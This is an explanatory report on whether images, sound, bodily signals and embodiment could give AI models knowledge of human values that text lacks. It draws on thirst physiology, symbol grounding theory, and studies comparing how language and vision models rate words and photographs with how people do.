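# Can images, sound, robots and interactive environments teach AI what text leaves out about human values?

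## What is text said to leave out about human values?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. Much of that writing concerns what people want, fear, admire and forbid, so a program that predicts it well learns a good deal about human values. Critics answer that people felt hunger, pain and attachment to one another long before they wrote about them, and doubt that the words fully convey the states that produced them. This report calls this claimed shortfall the value-grounding gap.

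An obvious remedy is to build multimodal models, which learn from more than one modality, or kind of input, such as text, images, sound or the positions of a robot's joints. Developers now build such models, and some of them act through real or simulated bodies. Whether this helps depends on what text leaves out, which is easier to see in a small physical example.

### A thirsty person and a glass of water

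Becker, Flaisch and colleagues (2017), in *From Thirst to Satiety*, had 24 people go without drink for seven hours and then take fifty 10-millilitre sips of mineral water inside a brain scanner. The volunteers held each sip in the mouth for ten seconds before swallowing, and rated their thirst and the pleasantness of the water from 1 to 7. Average thirst fell from 5.5 over the first ten sips to 2.3 over the last ten, and average pleasantness fell from 5.8 to 3.0. The water was the same throughout, so the fall in pleasantness must have come from a change in the drinkers.

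Suppose one volunteer writes, "I had drunk nothing since eleven, and the first mouthful was wonderful. By the end I was glad to stop." The account gives the cause of the thirst and two judgments about drinking, in order. A reader who has been thirsty can fill in the rest from memory, but one who never has been can rely only on what else people have written about thirst.

Video adds timing, posture and facial expression. These would add quite a lot at an ordinary table, where thirsty people gulp and then slow down, but very little in the scanner, where a cue paced every swallow. A camera there would have recorded much the same sip fifty times while the pleasantness ratings dropped by nearly half.

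A body sensor would do better there. *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes two small brain structures that detect when sodium or the overall concentration of the body's fluids rises, and pass the signal on to the cortex to evoke thirst. Experiments on monkeys in *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation* suggest that blood concentration is one of the main quantities the animal uses to compute how much water is worth. A sensor that tracked blood concentration would provide information that is in neither the diary nor the video. It still wouldn't explain all drinking, because a pleasant flavour can override the body's control of its fluid balance in humans, according to *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*.

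When researchers used light to switch on certain neurons in one of those two structures in mice, the mice began to drink at once. The stimulation was also negatively reinforcing, which means that animals learn to do whatever makes it stop. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* suggests that the stimulation creates an unpleasant state which drives the mouse to find water. So thirst includes both a measurement of the blood and a drive to change it. A diary or a sensor log can describe that drive, and may predict its effects rather well, but storing the log does not make a computer thirsty.

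### Three ways to close the gap

"Closing the gap" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always have the same one in mind.

The least demanding achievement is predicting valuations, which means giving the judgement or rating that people would give. A system does this for the scanner experiment if it answers about 5.8 for the early sips and 3.0 for the late ones. The volunteers' pleasantness ratings varied around those averages with a standard deviation of about one point, so a system that knew only how many sips someone had taken could not be expected to predict individual ratings much more closely than that. The gap closes for this achievement when the system's errors are no larger than the unpredictable disagreement among people.

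Identifying drives is harder. A drive is an innate tendency to find some states rewarding and others aversive, and identifying drives means working out which motives produced what people did and said. The volunteers rated the water less pleasant as they drank, but fifty identical trials are also tedious, and boredom would lower the ratings too. Becker and colleagues raised this possibility and ran a control analysis for habituation and fatigue. Hunger ratings stayed level across the session, which is some evidence against a general decline in every rating. Changing the situation would help separate the two explanations, since salted nuts should make the water pleasant again if satiety caused the decline, and a new task should if boredom did. A system closes the gap in this second sense when it predicts such results correctly and for the right reason.

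A system has a motive when it is disposed to act because some state of affairs counts as good or bad for the system itself. This differs in kind from predicting what people value. The thirsty mouse has a motive but cannot predict anybody's ratings. A nurse who has just finished a cup of tea can tell that a patient is thirsty and how welcome water would be, without wanting any. Since animals and people can so easily have the motive without the prediction, or the prediction without the motive, a high score on predicting valuations does not establish that a machine has a motive, and the lack of a motive does not by itself show that the machine predicts badly.

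### The symbol grounding problem

The worry about text is older than language models, and it began as a worry about meaning. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to more entries, so the learner never reaches the things the words are about. A footnote adds that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary, and the text used to train a language model is uncomfortably similar. The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols inside a system could mean something to the system itself, not just to the people who read them. Harnad's answer relied on the senses. The system first needs internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, then detectors, mostly learned, for the features that separate horses, say, from everything else.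 Names attach to the detectors. After that, the system can learn much from words alone. For example, someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can recognise a first zebra from the description "horse with stripes". *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still treats text as ungrounded in Harnad's sense.

Harnad's recipe concerns the ability to pick things out, which may not be enough for values. A camera could supply detectors for "glass" and "water", but "thirsty" is harder because it refers to a state inside the body. Psychologists distinguish the five outward senses from interoception, the sensing of the body's interior, and *Abstract concepts* counts signals from the lungs, guts, joints and arteries as a further source of grounding for abstract ideas. *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge* offers some support, reporting that people rate abstract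 words as more strongly tied to interoceptive experience than concrete words, partly but not wholly because emotion words tend to be abstract. Most words for values, such as "fair", "shameful" and "cruel", are also abstract.

Interoception detects states inside the body, but affect, or feeling, also has valence, meaning it is pleasant or unpleasant to whoever feels it. A word can therefore be grounded in two ways. It is grounded in perception if its user can detect what it refers to, inside or outside the body, and in affect if it connects to states that are good or bad for the user. A machine with a probe in someone's bloodstream could ground "thirsty" in perception. It could ground the word in affect only if lacking water were bad for the machine itself.

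### How a multimodal model learns

A text-only model splits writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It uses the vectors so far to estimate the probability of each possible next token. Training compares this estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable in that context. The first stage of training, called pretraining, repeats this process over hundreds of billions of words and gives the model most of its knowledge.

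To add pictures, developers usually join three components, which Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call the modality encoder, the modality interface and the language model. They work in this order:

1. The encoder converts an image, a sound or a stretch of video into vectors.
2. The interface translates those vectors into a form that the language model can combine with its vectors for words.
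3. The language model processes everything together and produces text. Some systems add a generator that produces images or speech.

One common way to train the encoder is to show it many captioned pictures and have it predict whether a given picture and caption belong together. This places the vector for a photograph of a woman draining a glass near the vector for "a thirsty hiker drinks". Text alone could not have created this link between images and words. The task is still prediction, though, and the training score depends on whether the match is correct, not on whether the hiker feels relief.

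More and better recordings would not change this, as a thought experiment in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) illustrates. In it, millions of people have implants that record everything they sense and every movement they make from birth. A network then learns from the recordings by predicting the next few seconds from the seconds before. It would have far more information about the world than any reader of text, and its words would be richly connected to sights, sounds and movements. Yet it would learn in the same way as a language model, from data that other creatures produced through their own interactions with the world. The paper concludes that even perfect sensory recordings would not by themselves guarantee that the network's vectors refer to anything, because linking words to sensory vectors ties one representation to another.

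One can take the case further for motives than they do. If the implant also logged how concentrated the blood is, the network would learn that concentration rises over an afternoon without water and that drinking tends to follow. But it would score just as well for correctly predicting that a man will stay thirsty as for correctly predicting that he will drink.

### Data and reward

Data are records of what happened. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and so determines which behaviour a learning system strengthens. The two are easy to confuse because developers often write reward functions after looking at data, and because pretraining also uses a score. That score rates the model's predictions, whereas a reward function can rate the outcome itself.

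Two engineers with the same complete log of the fifty sips could each build a machine that hands out water and train it with a different rule, because the log is compatible with both rules and does not contain either. One rule gives a point for every 10 millilitres drunk, so the machine learns to keep pouring. The other rewards each step that brings the drinker's blood closer to its healthy concentration. That machine learns to stop once the deficit has gone, because another sip earns nothing.

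Animals are born with some of the rule that links bodily state to value. A rat that is short of sodium will seek out a strong salt solution and drink it eagerly the first time it encounters one. *Parallels and Overlap* uses this case to show how far the value of a fluid depends on the state of the body. Rats with enough sodium react to the same taste with a mixture of liking and disgust. If a system only predicts from records, and those records contain nothing about salt, it would have no basis for predicting how rats respond to it.

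After pretraining, developers usually give a language model a reward function through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer. This ties the model's behaviour to what people value more directly than prediction does, but the reward depends on whether the judges like the reply. An answer about dehydration can earn a high reward whether or not anyone gets a drink. Whether having any reward function amounts to having a motive is a separate question.

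### Three positions

One group holds that text already carries most of what matters. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that language models have an elementary grasp of meaning because very large bodies of text somehow mirror the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a model can refer to things without senses or a body. They cite an experiment in which GPT-3, an early large language model, was given a few colour names paired with numerical colour codes and then produced good codes for related colours it had not been shown. These arguments are about meaning, and they extend to values only if wanting something, such as water, shapes what people write about it as reliably as the relations among colours shape the use of colour words. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept part of this view but deny that models understand anything. They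 argue that models get round the grounding problem by using content that humans have already grounded. Their formal scheme counts an answer as sound when everything it claims lies within what a well-informed person could draw from reliable content. The scheme also includes direct experience of the world for humans, but not for models.

A second group holds that senses and action supply what text leaves out. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, is surprised by what ChatGPT can do but finds that it lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding" for its words. Harnad (2003), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (an encyclopedia entry, not the 1990 paper of the same title), defines grounding as the capacity to pick out what words refer to by sensing the world and acting in it without help, so captioned photographs would not satisfy him. Others see multimodal training alone as a potential solution. Jones,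 Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, take this view and test whether such models pick up on features that a sentence implies but does not state. The models were sensitive to implied colour and shape, but not to implied size, orientation or volume. The computer scientist Yann LeCun reaches a related view from the amount of data that arrives through the senses.

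The third position is that only internal states can fill the gap. Kadambi and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, write that present models parse "hunger" "without ever knowing need". In their view, signals from inside the body are more than one extra modality, because an organism must keep its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits or die, but doesn't have to do the same for what it sees. They therefore want developers to give models internal states to regulate, alongside interaction with the outside world. Harnad reaches a similar position for a different reason. He allows that even a robot that lived among people undetected for a lifetime might feel nothing, and its words would then lack something that human words have. For him the missing ingredient is feeling, whereas Kadambi and colleagues start from regulation, and a machine could conceivably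 keep its own variables within limits while feeling nothing.

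## How much do language models already capture of bodily and emotional experience?

Researchers can test part of this disagreement by asking people and models the same questions about the same words. Psychologists have already collected the human answers in tables called word-rating norms. A few dozen volunteers rate each word on a numerical scale, for example from very calming to very exciting, and their average rating becomes the norm for that word.

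*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) used two of these tables. The Glasgow norms cover 5,553 English words, with about 33 raters for each. The paper used seven of the Glasgow scales, including valence, arousal and imageability (how easily a word brings an image to mind). The Lancaster norms cover about 40,000 words and record, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience each concept through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. One of the six senses is interoception, which the questionnaire calls "sensations inside your body".

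The two tables share 4,442 words. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each rated all of them four times, following nearly the same instructions as the volunteers. Most of the changes were practical, such as describing pictures in words and specifying the answer format. But when the researchers asked how much the model experienced a word through its senses, it kept replying that it had no biological body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it. With that wording, the model's scores are predictions of what people would answer rather than reports of any experience of its own.

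### Ratings of feelings and ratings of the body

The table gives Spearman correlations between the average human ratings and the average model ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings put the words in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The last column gives the correlation between the Glasgow ratings and an independent set of human ratings, where Xu and colleagues report one.

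| Scale | GPT-3.5 and people | GPT-4 and people | Two sets of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Dominance (how much in control a word makes people feel) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 | |
| Actions of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 | |

GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad words are match human ratings as closely as one group of people's ratings match another's. Its arousal ratings match human ratings poorly, but the two human groups match each other no better. Ratings on the bodily scales were less accurate. The median correlation with human ratings over the eleven sensory and motor scales was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4, compared with 0.64 and 0.77 over the other seven scales. Both models also did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, which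 is a concern here because words for values tend to be abstract.

GPT-4 did better on interoception (how much people feel a word inside their bodies) than on most of the bodily scales. Xu and colleagues correlated each volunteer's ratings with those of other volunteers, and then with those of a single run of each model. On interoception, touch, sight, taste and actions of the hand or arm, GPT-4 matched individual people about as well as they matched one another, and GPT-3.5 did not. Neither model reached the human level on hearing, smell or the other four motor scales. Individuals differ a lot on these scales, so the human level is a fairly low standard. GPT-4 was also less consistent on interoception, where its four runs agreed at 0.65 (1 is perfect consistency), than on valence, where they agreed at 0.95.

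A later version of the work, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, added two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, reports that models again matched people best on the scales that do not involve the body, less well on those for the senses, and least well on those for movement.

Both sets of norms, and the extra norms that the researchers used as a check, were public before OpenAI trained these models, so GPT-4's training data may have included some of the answers. This matters a good deal for theories of how a model could learn about bodies from ordinary prose, and less for whether the model can predict people's answers, although scores on well-known word lists may overstate that ability.

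### Why images cannot take all the credit for GPT-4

GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 may come from images, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images and text but GPT-3.5 only on text. If so, the gains should be largest on the scales most closely tied to sight. Xu and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly people's ratings on each scale correlate with their visual ratings, then comparing that with GPT-4's gain on the same scale. Across the 18 scales, the correlation between these two measures was 0.77. It weakened, and sometimes reversed, when they replaced sight with a less visual scale.

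This is suggestive, but the researchers themselves say the effect of images is hard to isolate. OpenAI has published little about how the two models differ, so changes in size, text or training method may also have helped. GPT-3.5 also had far more room to improve on sight, where it scored 0.27, than on valence, where it scored 0.90. The analysis ignored the sign of each correlation, so a scale would count as equally tied to sight whether visual words scored high or low on it. Interoception has both a strong tie to sight and a large gain, yet it is hard to see what photographs would teach a model about sensations inside the body.

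Results from later models make model size a serious rival explanation to image training. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 language models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, five of them sensory. For the text-only Llama 3.1 models, the average correlation with people's ratings on the sensory scales was −0.16 at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.73 at 70 billion. The text model Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 on the same scales, while its vision-language relative of the same nominal size scored 0.30. These comparisons aren't controlled either, since related models can differ in more than size or image training. The same is true of Gemini's advantage over PaLM, which Hong Kong Polytechnic University cites as a second case of image training helping. Isolating the effect of image training requires pairs of models that differ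 only in whether they learned from images.

In the 2026 ratings, the strongest commercial models score between 0.84 and 0.89 on the sensory scales, so most of GPT-4's shortfall on sight, touch and taste has gone, at least on this test. Scores for movement still vary widely, with 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Model size makes almost no difference to ratings of emotion, morality, thought and whether a word is positive or negative. The small Llama model did very poorly on the sensory scales but scored 0.74 on this group, and the much larger Llama model scored 0.75.

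### Repairing the shortfall with more ratings

If a model rates sensory words badly, its developer can also fine-tune it on human ratings, which means giving the finished model further training on this narrower task. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model accepts images, but its ratings of how strongly people experience words through sight had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings, so exposure to images does not guarantee a good score.

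They trained one copy on English ratings for six senses and five body parts, a second on Dutch ratings for the six senses only, and a third on questions and answers about the senses. This kind of training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its estimates closer to the correct figures.

The researchers scored the model by calculating the distance between every pair of words in the human ratings and in the model's ratings, then correlating the two sets of distances. "Thunder" and "whisper", for example, should be close together because both are heard, and far from "velvet", which is felt. For English words, the correlation rose from 0.19 before fine-tuning to 0.72 after fine-tuning on English ratings and 0.58 after fine-tuning on Dutch ones. For Dutch words, it rose from 0.13 to 0.72 with Dutch ratings and 0.64 with English ones.

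What the model learns in one language carries over to another, and some of it also carries over to movement. The copy with Dutch training was trained without any motor ratings, yet its match with people on the motor scales rose from 0.11 to 0.35. The original model gave the word "shouter" fairly similar ratings for every sense and body part, while the copy with English training rated it high for hearing and for actions of the mouth, as people do. Gains were smaller for taste and smell, probably because people rate most words near zero on those scales, which leaves the model little variation to learn from.

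The copy trained on questions and answers barely improved at rating words. It was no better than the original on five of the eleven scales, including interoception, and it rated much the same words accurately as before. Evidently a model can learn information about the senses in one format without using it in another.

Fine-tuning on a list of numbers was enough to raise the score, without a camera or skin sensor. A low score on a rating test is therefore poor evidence that a model needs senses to predict ratings. Improvement after fine-tuning is also poor evidence that the model has acquired anything like a sense.

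### What models mention when nobody asks about feelings

A rating question specifies which aspect of a word to consider, but people mostly talk about fairness or grief without such guidance. Chlapanis and colleagues also tested what models mention without it, by repeating two experiments in which people had listed whatever came to mind for a word.

The first used 293 abstract nouns. The instructions were to give four "associations/situations/properties" for each noun, as spontaneously as possible. The example was "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". A coder then sorted the answers into categories. "Hug" is sensorimotor, "friends" is social, "joy" is an internal state or emotion, and "sun" is a verbal association, which is linked to sympathy but does not describe it. The profile of "sympathy" is therefore 25% in each of the four categories.

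Suppose a model had answered "card", "charity", "virtue" and "hug" instead. A coder would probably count the first three as verbal associations, so the model's profile would be 75% verbal association, 25% sensorimotor and 0% feelings. That list would match the human one poorly, yet the same model might well answer 7 out of 7 if asked how strongly it relates "sympathy" to human emotion.

Chlapanis and colleagues used ten runs of each model to build such a profile for every noun. For each category, they correlated the model's percentages with people's across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. A model scores high only if it mentions feelings for the same words as people do, not just as often overall. The human ceiling is their estimate of the correlation between two independent groups of people. The second column of the table gives the average correlation on the 14 rating scales.

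| | Listing properties | Rating words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.270 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 |
| Human ceiling | 0.974 | 0.89 or 0.78 |

The Llama model had the best listing score of the 21 models, but its score was still very low. The models produced far more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and internal states. Their profiles were much more similar to one another than to the human profiles, even though competing companies had built them.

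The remaining gap on ratings is small, though its exact size is unclear. The paper's main text gives a human ceiling of about 0.89, while its appendix gives an average of 0.78 and describes the strongest models as essentially at the ceiling. The gap is either about 0.13 or close to zero, much smaller than the 0.6 gap between the best model and people on listing.

Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, lists properties about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but rates words far worse. Whatever makes a model better at rating evidently does little to improve its lists. The simplest explanation is that the strong models contain information about emotion and use it when a question mentions emotion, but tend to answer open requests with words that often occur together in text.

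Evidence from inside two Gemma models fits this. Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to become active for one sort of content. They recorded the features just before the model began to list properties. For most groups of scales, the best-matching features had correlations between 0.6 and 0.8 with the human ratings. When the researchers artificially increased the activity of a feature linked to internal states in the smaller model, it listed 9.4% more properties of that kind. The features also respond to other content, and the researchers treat this part of the work as exploratory. Still, some of the relevant information seems to be present in the model when it leaves that information out of the list.

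### How far to trust the listing result

A language model did the coding. It agreed with an expert's labels 67% of the time, compared with 77% agreement between two human coders in the original study. But when the researchers replaced the machine labels with human ones for three leading models, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01.

The language difference could matter more, because the human lists in the first experiment were for German words and the models saw English translations. The second experiment avoids this problem by using 236 abstract English words. It also used a different task, in which participants wrote five clues to help a partner guess each word. The best model reached 0.36, compared with a human ceiling of 0.91, so translation can't explain much of the gap.

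The ceiling is somewhat demanding because it compares one group of people with another, and averaging over a group smooths out personal oddities. Ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times. A single volunteer's lists would also match the group less well than a second group's would, and comparing single volunteers with the group would show by how much. Averaging probably accounts for part of the gap, but it doesn't explain why all 21 models differ from people in the same direction.

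Chlapanis and colleagues regard the problem as specific to abstract words, but their figures are less clear on this. Although the models did better on concrete words, the best of them reached only 0.53, against a human ceiling above 0.9. Some of the gap seems to come from how models respond to listing tasks in general. The researchers also doubt that more text would help, since larger models did no better. They may be right, but adding images, at least as developers now use them, has not made the lists look human either. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Claude models learned from images as well as text, and all of them scored below the text-only Llama model on listing.

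### From words to valuations

These results suggest that text already carries a great deal of the information needed to predict people's valuations. When asked directly how good, exciting or emotional a word is, models give answers close to the human average, and even small models do this fairly well for emotion and morality. The difficulty arises when the question doesn't mention the feeling. Someone who asks for help with moving a parent into a care home may not mention guilt, and a model that rates the word "guilt" accurately might not bring it up. Nobody has shown that the listing result extends to advice, though this would be easy to test. Asking Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned models to list properties would also help show whether training on ratings changes what a model mentions unasked.

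Word ratings have another limit, which adding more words would not remove. The norms give "water" a single valence, averaged over people who were presumably neither very thirsty nor full. Becker and colleagues' volunteers liked the same water much less after drinking their fill. A model could therefore match every norm in both tables and still misjudge how much someone would like water after drinking plenty of it.

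## Does adding images bring a model closer to human feeling and moral judgement?

Pictures might carry information about feeling that words leave out. The word "water" has a single average emotional rating, but people feel differently about a photograph of a mountain stream than about one of a flooded kitchen. Researchers can measure how much pictures convey about feeling by showing photographs to computer vision networks that weren't trained to predict emotions, then checking how well the networks' internal activity predicts people's feelings about the same photographs.

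### Networks that process pictures and feel nothing

Conwell, Graham and colleagues did this on a large scale in *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), using 180 networks trained on ordinary vision tasks, such as naming the object in a picture. The same team had already reported the method and main figures in a conference summary, *Affectless Visual Machines Explain a Majority of Variance in Human Visual Affect* (2024). They used 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. In earlier studies, 822 people had rated the photographs for valence and arousal, and 751 had rated them for beauty. A second set of 512 images, showing art, faces, landscapes and buildings, had beauty ratings only.

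The procedure was the same for each network:

1. The researchers ran every photograph through the network and recorded the activity in each layer, which gave a long list of numbers for each photograph.
2. They used some of the photographs to fit a linear regression. This gives each number a weight, so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the average human rating.
3. They used the same weights to predict the ratings of the remaining photographs, and compared the predictions with the real averages.

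The network itself did not change at any point. Only the weights came from human ratings.

The researchers report how much of the explainable variance a network predicts. Explainable variance is the part of the differences between ratings that is not noise among raters. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of beauty, calculates this share as r²/c², where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings and c is the reliability of the average human ratings, estimated by comparing one half of the raters with the other. For beauty, c is 0.988, so a network whose predictions correlate at 0.80 with the human ratings predicts 0.64/0.976, or about 66%, of the explainable variance.

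With valence, arousal and beauty pooled, the average network predicted 53% of the explainable variance and the best predicted 72%. For arousal and beauty, the average network came about as close to the group's average as the most typical third of viewers did. That is a good result for software with no body, although it leaves a fair amount of the variance unexplained.

Networks trained on pictures predicted the ratings better than networks with random internal numbers. The later layers, which respond to more complex patterns, predicted them better than the early ones. Graham and colleagues also compared 24 networks that had each learned a different visual task, and those trained to recognise objects and scenes made the best predictions. These results suggest that the predictions depend heavily on what a picture shows, and less on simple properties such as edges. In the second set of images,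 landscapes were among the easiest to predict, while people and art were among the hardest.

Some of the 180 networks were trained on captions as well as pictures, so they were not purely visual. But networks trained without category labels did as well as those trained with them, so the result doesn't seem to depend on verbal labels. The team takes the result as support for an "information-processing account" of feelings about images, in which the brain assigns emotional value at a stage close to perception.

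### What a caption loses

The companion study tested how much of this information words can capture. It used the same 900 photographs and their beauty ratings, and began with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP's image features predicted about 83% of the explainable variance in the beauty ratings.

Conwell and colleagues then passed CLIP's output for each photograph to GPT-2, an early language model, through a small adapter. While GPT-2 processed the visual vectors, the regression could predict beauty equally well from GPT-2's internal activity and from CLIP's. When GPT-2 then wrote a caption and the researchers fed only that caption back to it, the score fell to 39%. A plain count of the words in each caption scored 19%. So most of the information about beauty was preserved in GPT-2's internal activity but not in a one-sentence caption.

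Better captions and a better text model raised the score to 60%, the highest for words alone. This improvement is a reason not to treat the remaining 23-point gap as a measure of what language can't express. One set of captions scored 42% when GPT-2 converted it into numbers and 60% when a different text model did, so part of the original shortfall came from the text model. The captioning systems also made mistakes that no person would make. Long, careful descriptions written by people might close more of the gap, but the study used only machine captions.

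Comparing captions with CLIP also slightly overstates what images contribute, because CLIP was trained on captions as well as images. Eighteen networks trained only on images predicted 61% on average, about the same as the best captions. The strongest, trained on roughly a billion images, reached 75%.

To measure the effect of language separately, Conwell and colleagues compared networks that had the same design and used the same 15 million captioned pictures. One learned only from the pictures, by recognising altered copies of the same photograph. A second learned only to match pictures with captions, and a third did both. The third beat the first by 6.7 percentage points of explainable variance, while the second beat it by only 1 point, which is indistinguishable from no difference. Adding language to vision therefore gives a small gain for beauty, provided the network keeps its visual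 training. The experiment does not test the effect of adding images to a language model, which is what the developer of such a model wants to know.

### What the human ratings contribute

Suppose raters with the opposite of human taste scored the same 900 photographs, so that every rating was reversed. The regression would reverse the sign of every weight, and each network would predict exactly as much of the variance as before. The network's features can separate a beach from a rubbish heap, but only the ratings used to fit the regression make the beach the better of the two.

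The result is still informative, because a weighted sum can only use distinctions that are already fairly plain in the network's activity, and untrained networks don't have enough of them. Learning to process photographs evidently produces many of the distinctions that human feelings follow, so several hundred rated pictures are enough to predict the ratings of other pictures. GPT-4, by contrast, rated words without anyone fitting weights for it. It could say that "grief" is unpleasant and "picnic" pleasant, presumably because people write constantly about which things are good and bad. Pictures seem to add finer distinctions between things, while text or human ratings indicate which things people prefer.

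Like the word norms, the picture ratings are each averaged over a hundred or more people. Averaging removes most of the effect of temporary states such as thirst, so the ratings contain little information about how feelings change with the condition of the body.

Accurately predicting people's ratings also does not identify the drive behind them. People may like pictures of lakes because lakes offer water or because the pictures remind them of holidays there, and the regression would fit the ratings equally well either way.

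### Does training on images change the meaning of words?

In the experiments so far, researchers give a network a picture and ask about that picture. People who think images ground language expect learning from images to make a model represent words in a more human way even when no picture is present.

In *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) tested this with pairs of models that differ in little besides image training. SimCSE and MCSE both start from BERT, an older language model. SimCSE had extra training on a million sentences from Wikipedia, and MCSE had the same extra training plus 83,000 captioned pictures. The researchers also tested VisualBERT, which adds pictures to BERT in another way, and CLAP, which learned from captioned sounds.

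The test used 320 nouns, half naming objects and half naming events. People had rated each noun on 48 aspects of experience, such as vision, hand action, harm and unpleasantness. Another source of data was 36 volunteers who had read the nouns in a brain scanner. The researchers compared each model with the experience ratings and the brain responses by correlating distances between words, as Wu and colleagues did.

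Image training made the models match the experience ratings less well. BERT's correlation with the ratings was 0.53 and SimCSE's was 0.52, compared with 0.45 for MCSE. VisualBERT also scored lower than BERT, and CLAP scored only 0.03. The models ranked in the same order when compared with brain responses. BERT's correlation there was 0.23, not far below the 0.27 for the experience ratings themselves. Once the researchers removed what each image-trained model shared with its text-only counterpart, its remaining correlation with the brain responses was zero.

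One explanation is that the models with pictures had adapted to the language of captions, so Bavaresco and Fernández repeated the test with sentences written like captions. All the models improved, but their ranking stayed the same. The researchers then analysed nouns for objects and events separately. The gap shrank for objects, where BERT and VisualBERT no longer differed reliably, but the text-only models kept a clear lead for events, which included social occasions and disasters. This counts against the hope that pictures will ground words for values, because such words have more in common with "funeral" than with "hammer". The researchers suggest that captions may shift a model's representations of words towards concrete meanings.

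All of these models are small by present standards. Bavaresco and Fernández left out recent vision-language models because those differ from text-only models in too many ways for a fair comparison. Training on more images might help, but CLIP's text encoder, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, matched the brain responses no better than BERT or SimCSE.

Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that adding images helps a model with the colour and shape a sentence implies, but not with implied size, orientation or volume. They used a method from psychology that pairs sentences with drawings. For example, one sentence puts an eagle in its nest and another puts it in the sky, while two drawings show the bird with its wings folded or spread. A model passes if its vector for each sentence is closer to its vector for the matching drawing. The main model was ImageBind, which handles pictures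 and sounds as well as text.

In a follow-up, ImageBind could match a drawing of an upright nail with a sentence calling the nail vertical, so it had information about orientation. But it failed to connect "vertical" with a sentence about hammering a nail into the floor. For size and loudness, it failed at both steps. Jones and colleagues point out that shape and colour are much the same for every observer, while apparent size and loudness depend on where the observer is. In one of their sentence pairs, a baby cries either in the next room or right beside the reader. The models missed this difference, which greatly affects how people feel and what they do.

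GPT-2, which had learned only from text, showed no sensitivity to any of the implied features when matching sentences with sentences. This is some evidence that pictures contribute something, but ImageBind's advantage over GPT-2 on this task could have been due to chance. ImageBind also did not fully account for how people responded. They took about 47 milliseconds longer when a picture did not fit the sentence, and most of this delay remained after the researchers controlled for ImageBind's similarity scores.

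In the last experiment, a model called ViLT predicted people's response times for implied shape better than CLIP did, after training on about 1% as many captioned pictures. ViLT processes words and image patches together from the start, whereas CLIP keeps them apart until the end. How a model combines words and images may matter more than how many pictures it has learned from, but the evidence is weak because a third model that also mixes the two did worse than CLIP.

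### Moral ratings of photographs

Moral judgement is a harder case than beauty because it often depends on who did what to whom and why, and a photograph may show little of that. In *Visual moral inference and communication*, Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) used 2,941 photographs that about 2,000 people had rated from blameworthy to praiseworthy. People had also rated each picture's relevance to the five concerns of moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

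The researchers used a Microsoft system to caption each photograph and fitted regressions to the human ratings, much as Conwell and colleagues had. The table gives R², the share of the total variance that each version predicted on photographs not used in the fitting. Unlike the beauty scores, these figures aren't adjusted for noise among the raters, so the two sets aren't comparable.

| Input | Blameworthy to praiseworthy | Average of all six ratings |
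|---|---|---|
| Single words from the caption | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Whole caption, best text model on average | 0.431 | 0.433 |
| Photograph in greyscale | 0.625 | 0.586 |
| Photograph in colour | 0.674 | 0.627 |
| Photograph and caption together | 0.676 | 0.632 |

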